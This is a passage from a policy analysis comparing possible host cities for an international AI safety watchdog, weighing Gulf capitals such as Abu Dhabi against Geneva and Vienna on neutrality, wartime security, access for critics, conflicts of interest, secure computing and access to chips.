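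Neutrality matters most if the watchdog is to include both the United States and China. The UAE and Singapore both belong to Washington's Pax Silica group, so neither is neutral in the way Austria was in 1957. Switzerland and Austria have better claims, though Russia no longer regards Switzerland as neutral because the Swiss adopted the European sanctions over Ukraine, and Austria is in the EU. Within the Gulf, Oman would be the most plausible neutral host. It has mediated between Iran and the United States for years, and it belongs to China's AI organisation while keeping good relations with Washington. But Oman has not signed the Call and has less money and technical experience than the UAE.

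**Security in wartime** is the Gulf's clearest disadvantage. Iran has already struck data centres in the UAE and Bahrain. Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha in September 2025 while Qatar was trying to broker a ceasefire in Gaza, so its role as a mediator did not protect it. IRENA's delegates could return when the bombing stopped, but a watchdog would be needed most during a crisis, when a government might suspect a rival of a secret training run and inspectors would have to move quickly. A closed airport could then hinder its work as much as a damaged building. The watchdog could keep a second office elsewhere, but members might reasonably ask why that office should not be the headquarters.

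Access for critics would also be difficult. IRENA's draft agreement with the UAE mentions observers from outside organisations but does not list them among the people whose entry the host must not obstruct. The UN's agreement with the United States does include accredited journalists and recognised non-governmental organisations. A watchdog would need at least as much access as the UN agreement gives, because it would rely partly on whistleblowers and outside researchers who find faults that companies have missed.

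Legal access might not be enough to make critics feel safe, and a researcher with evidence against an Emirati company would have good reason to report it elsewhere. Pericàs Riera (2026), in *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, describes a real-time facial recognition system used by police in Dubai, and more than 1,600 cameras in Riyadh's parks that alert officials to "unauthorized gatherings". She also reports the charge that some Arab governments use ethical principles for AI to gain legitimacy abroad while exempting their own security services. In 2018 the UAE arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching its security policy. A court sentenced him to life in prison for spying, which he denied, and the president pardoned him days later. During the 2023 climate conference in Dubai, the authorities began a mass trial of more than 80 dissidents.

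In 2006 Singapore barred more than 20 activists whom the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had accredited for their annual meetings there, and let most of them in only after both institutions protested. Criticising the host is much easier in Geneva and Vienna, and this is probably their greatest advantage after neutrality.

The Gulf funds' stakes in AI companies and the data centres on Emirati and Saudi land would create a **conflict of interest**. Other candidates have such interests too, though none combines the two on the same scale. Singapore's state fund GIC helped lead the same Anthropic funding round as Abu Dhabi's MGX, and several American developers have research offices in Zurich. A watchdog in Abu Dhabi could send inspectors from another office to check Emirati sites and publish their reports in full. That would help, but staff at headquarters would still depend on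 the host for visas, housing and their children's school places.

**Secure computing** may matter more for a watchdog than for any earlier international body. It would hold test questions that developers must not see, inspection reports and perhaps copies of models worth billions of dollars. A headquarters agreement can bar the host from the server room but cannot prevent hacking. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel settled US criminal charges over hacking work for an Emirati company. European hosts also pose risks. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to other governments, and Austrian law has long punished spying only if it harms Austria. Wherever the watchdog was based, it would need its own machines and guards, and should assume that someone was trying to break into its systems.

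The Gulf has the electricity and buildings for a large test laboratory. But the chips would need an American licence, since even the UAE's exemption does not cover international organisations. Washington could slow the watchdog down by withholding that licence. Switzerland has a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips, so a body in Geneva could start testing sooner if the Swiss gave it time on the machine.

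On these tests, Geneva and Vienna are stronger candidates than any Gulf capital for a watchdog that inspects rival powers. Abu Dhabi has a better case if the body only sets standards, trains officials and helps poorer countries test the models they use. That work is closer to what IRENA does, and Gulf money would help it more than neutrality would. Delegates from many African and Asian countries might also find Abu Dhabi easier to reach than Geneva, and a seat outside Europe would answer the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules.

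Under the 2009 deal, Germany lost the headquarters but kept the technical centre, which has become a large part of the agency. Instead of a headquarters, a Gulf state could offer to host a regional inspection office, as Canada and Japan do for the IAEA, or a school for testers from countries that have no AI security institute. An inspection office would be close to the data centres that inspectors wanted to see, while test questions, model files and whistleblowers' reports stayed somewhere safer. It would bring the host less prestige than a headquarters, but rival governments would have fewer reasons to object.
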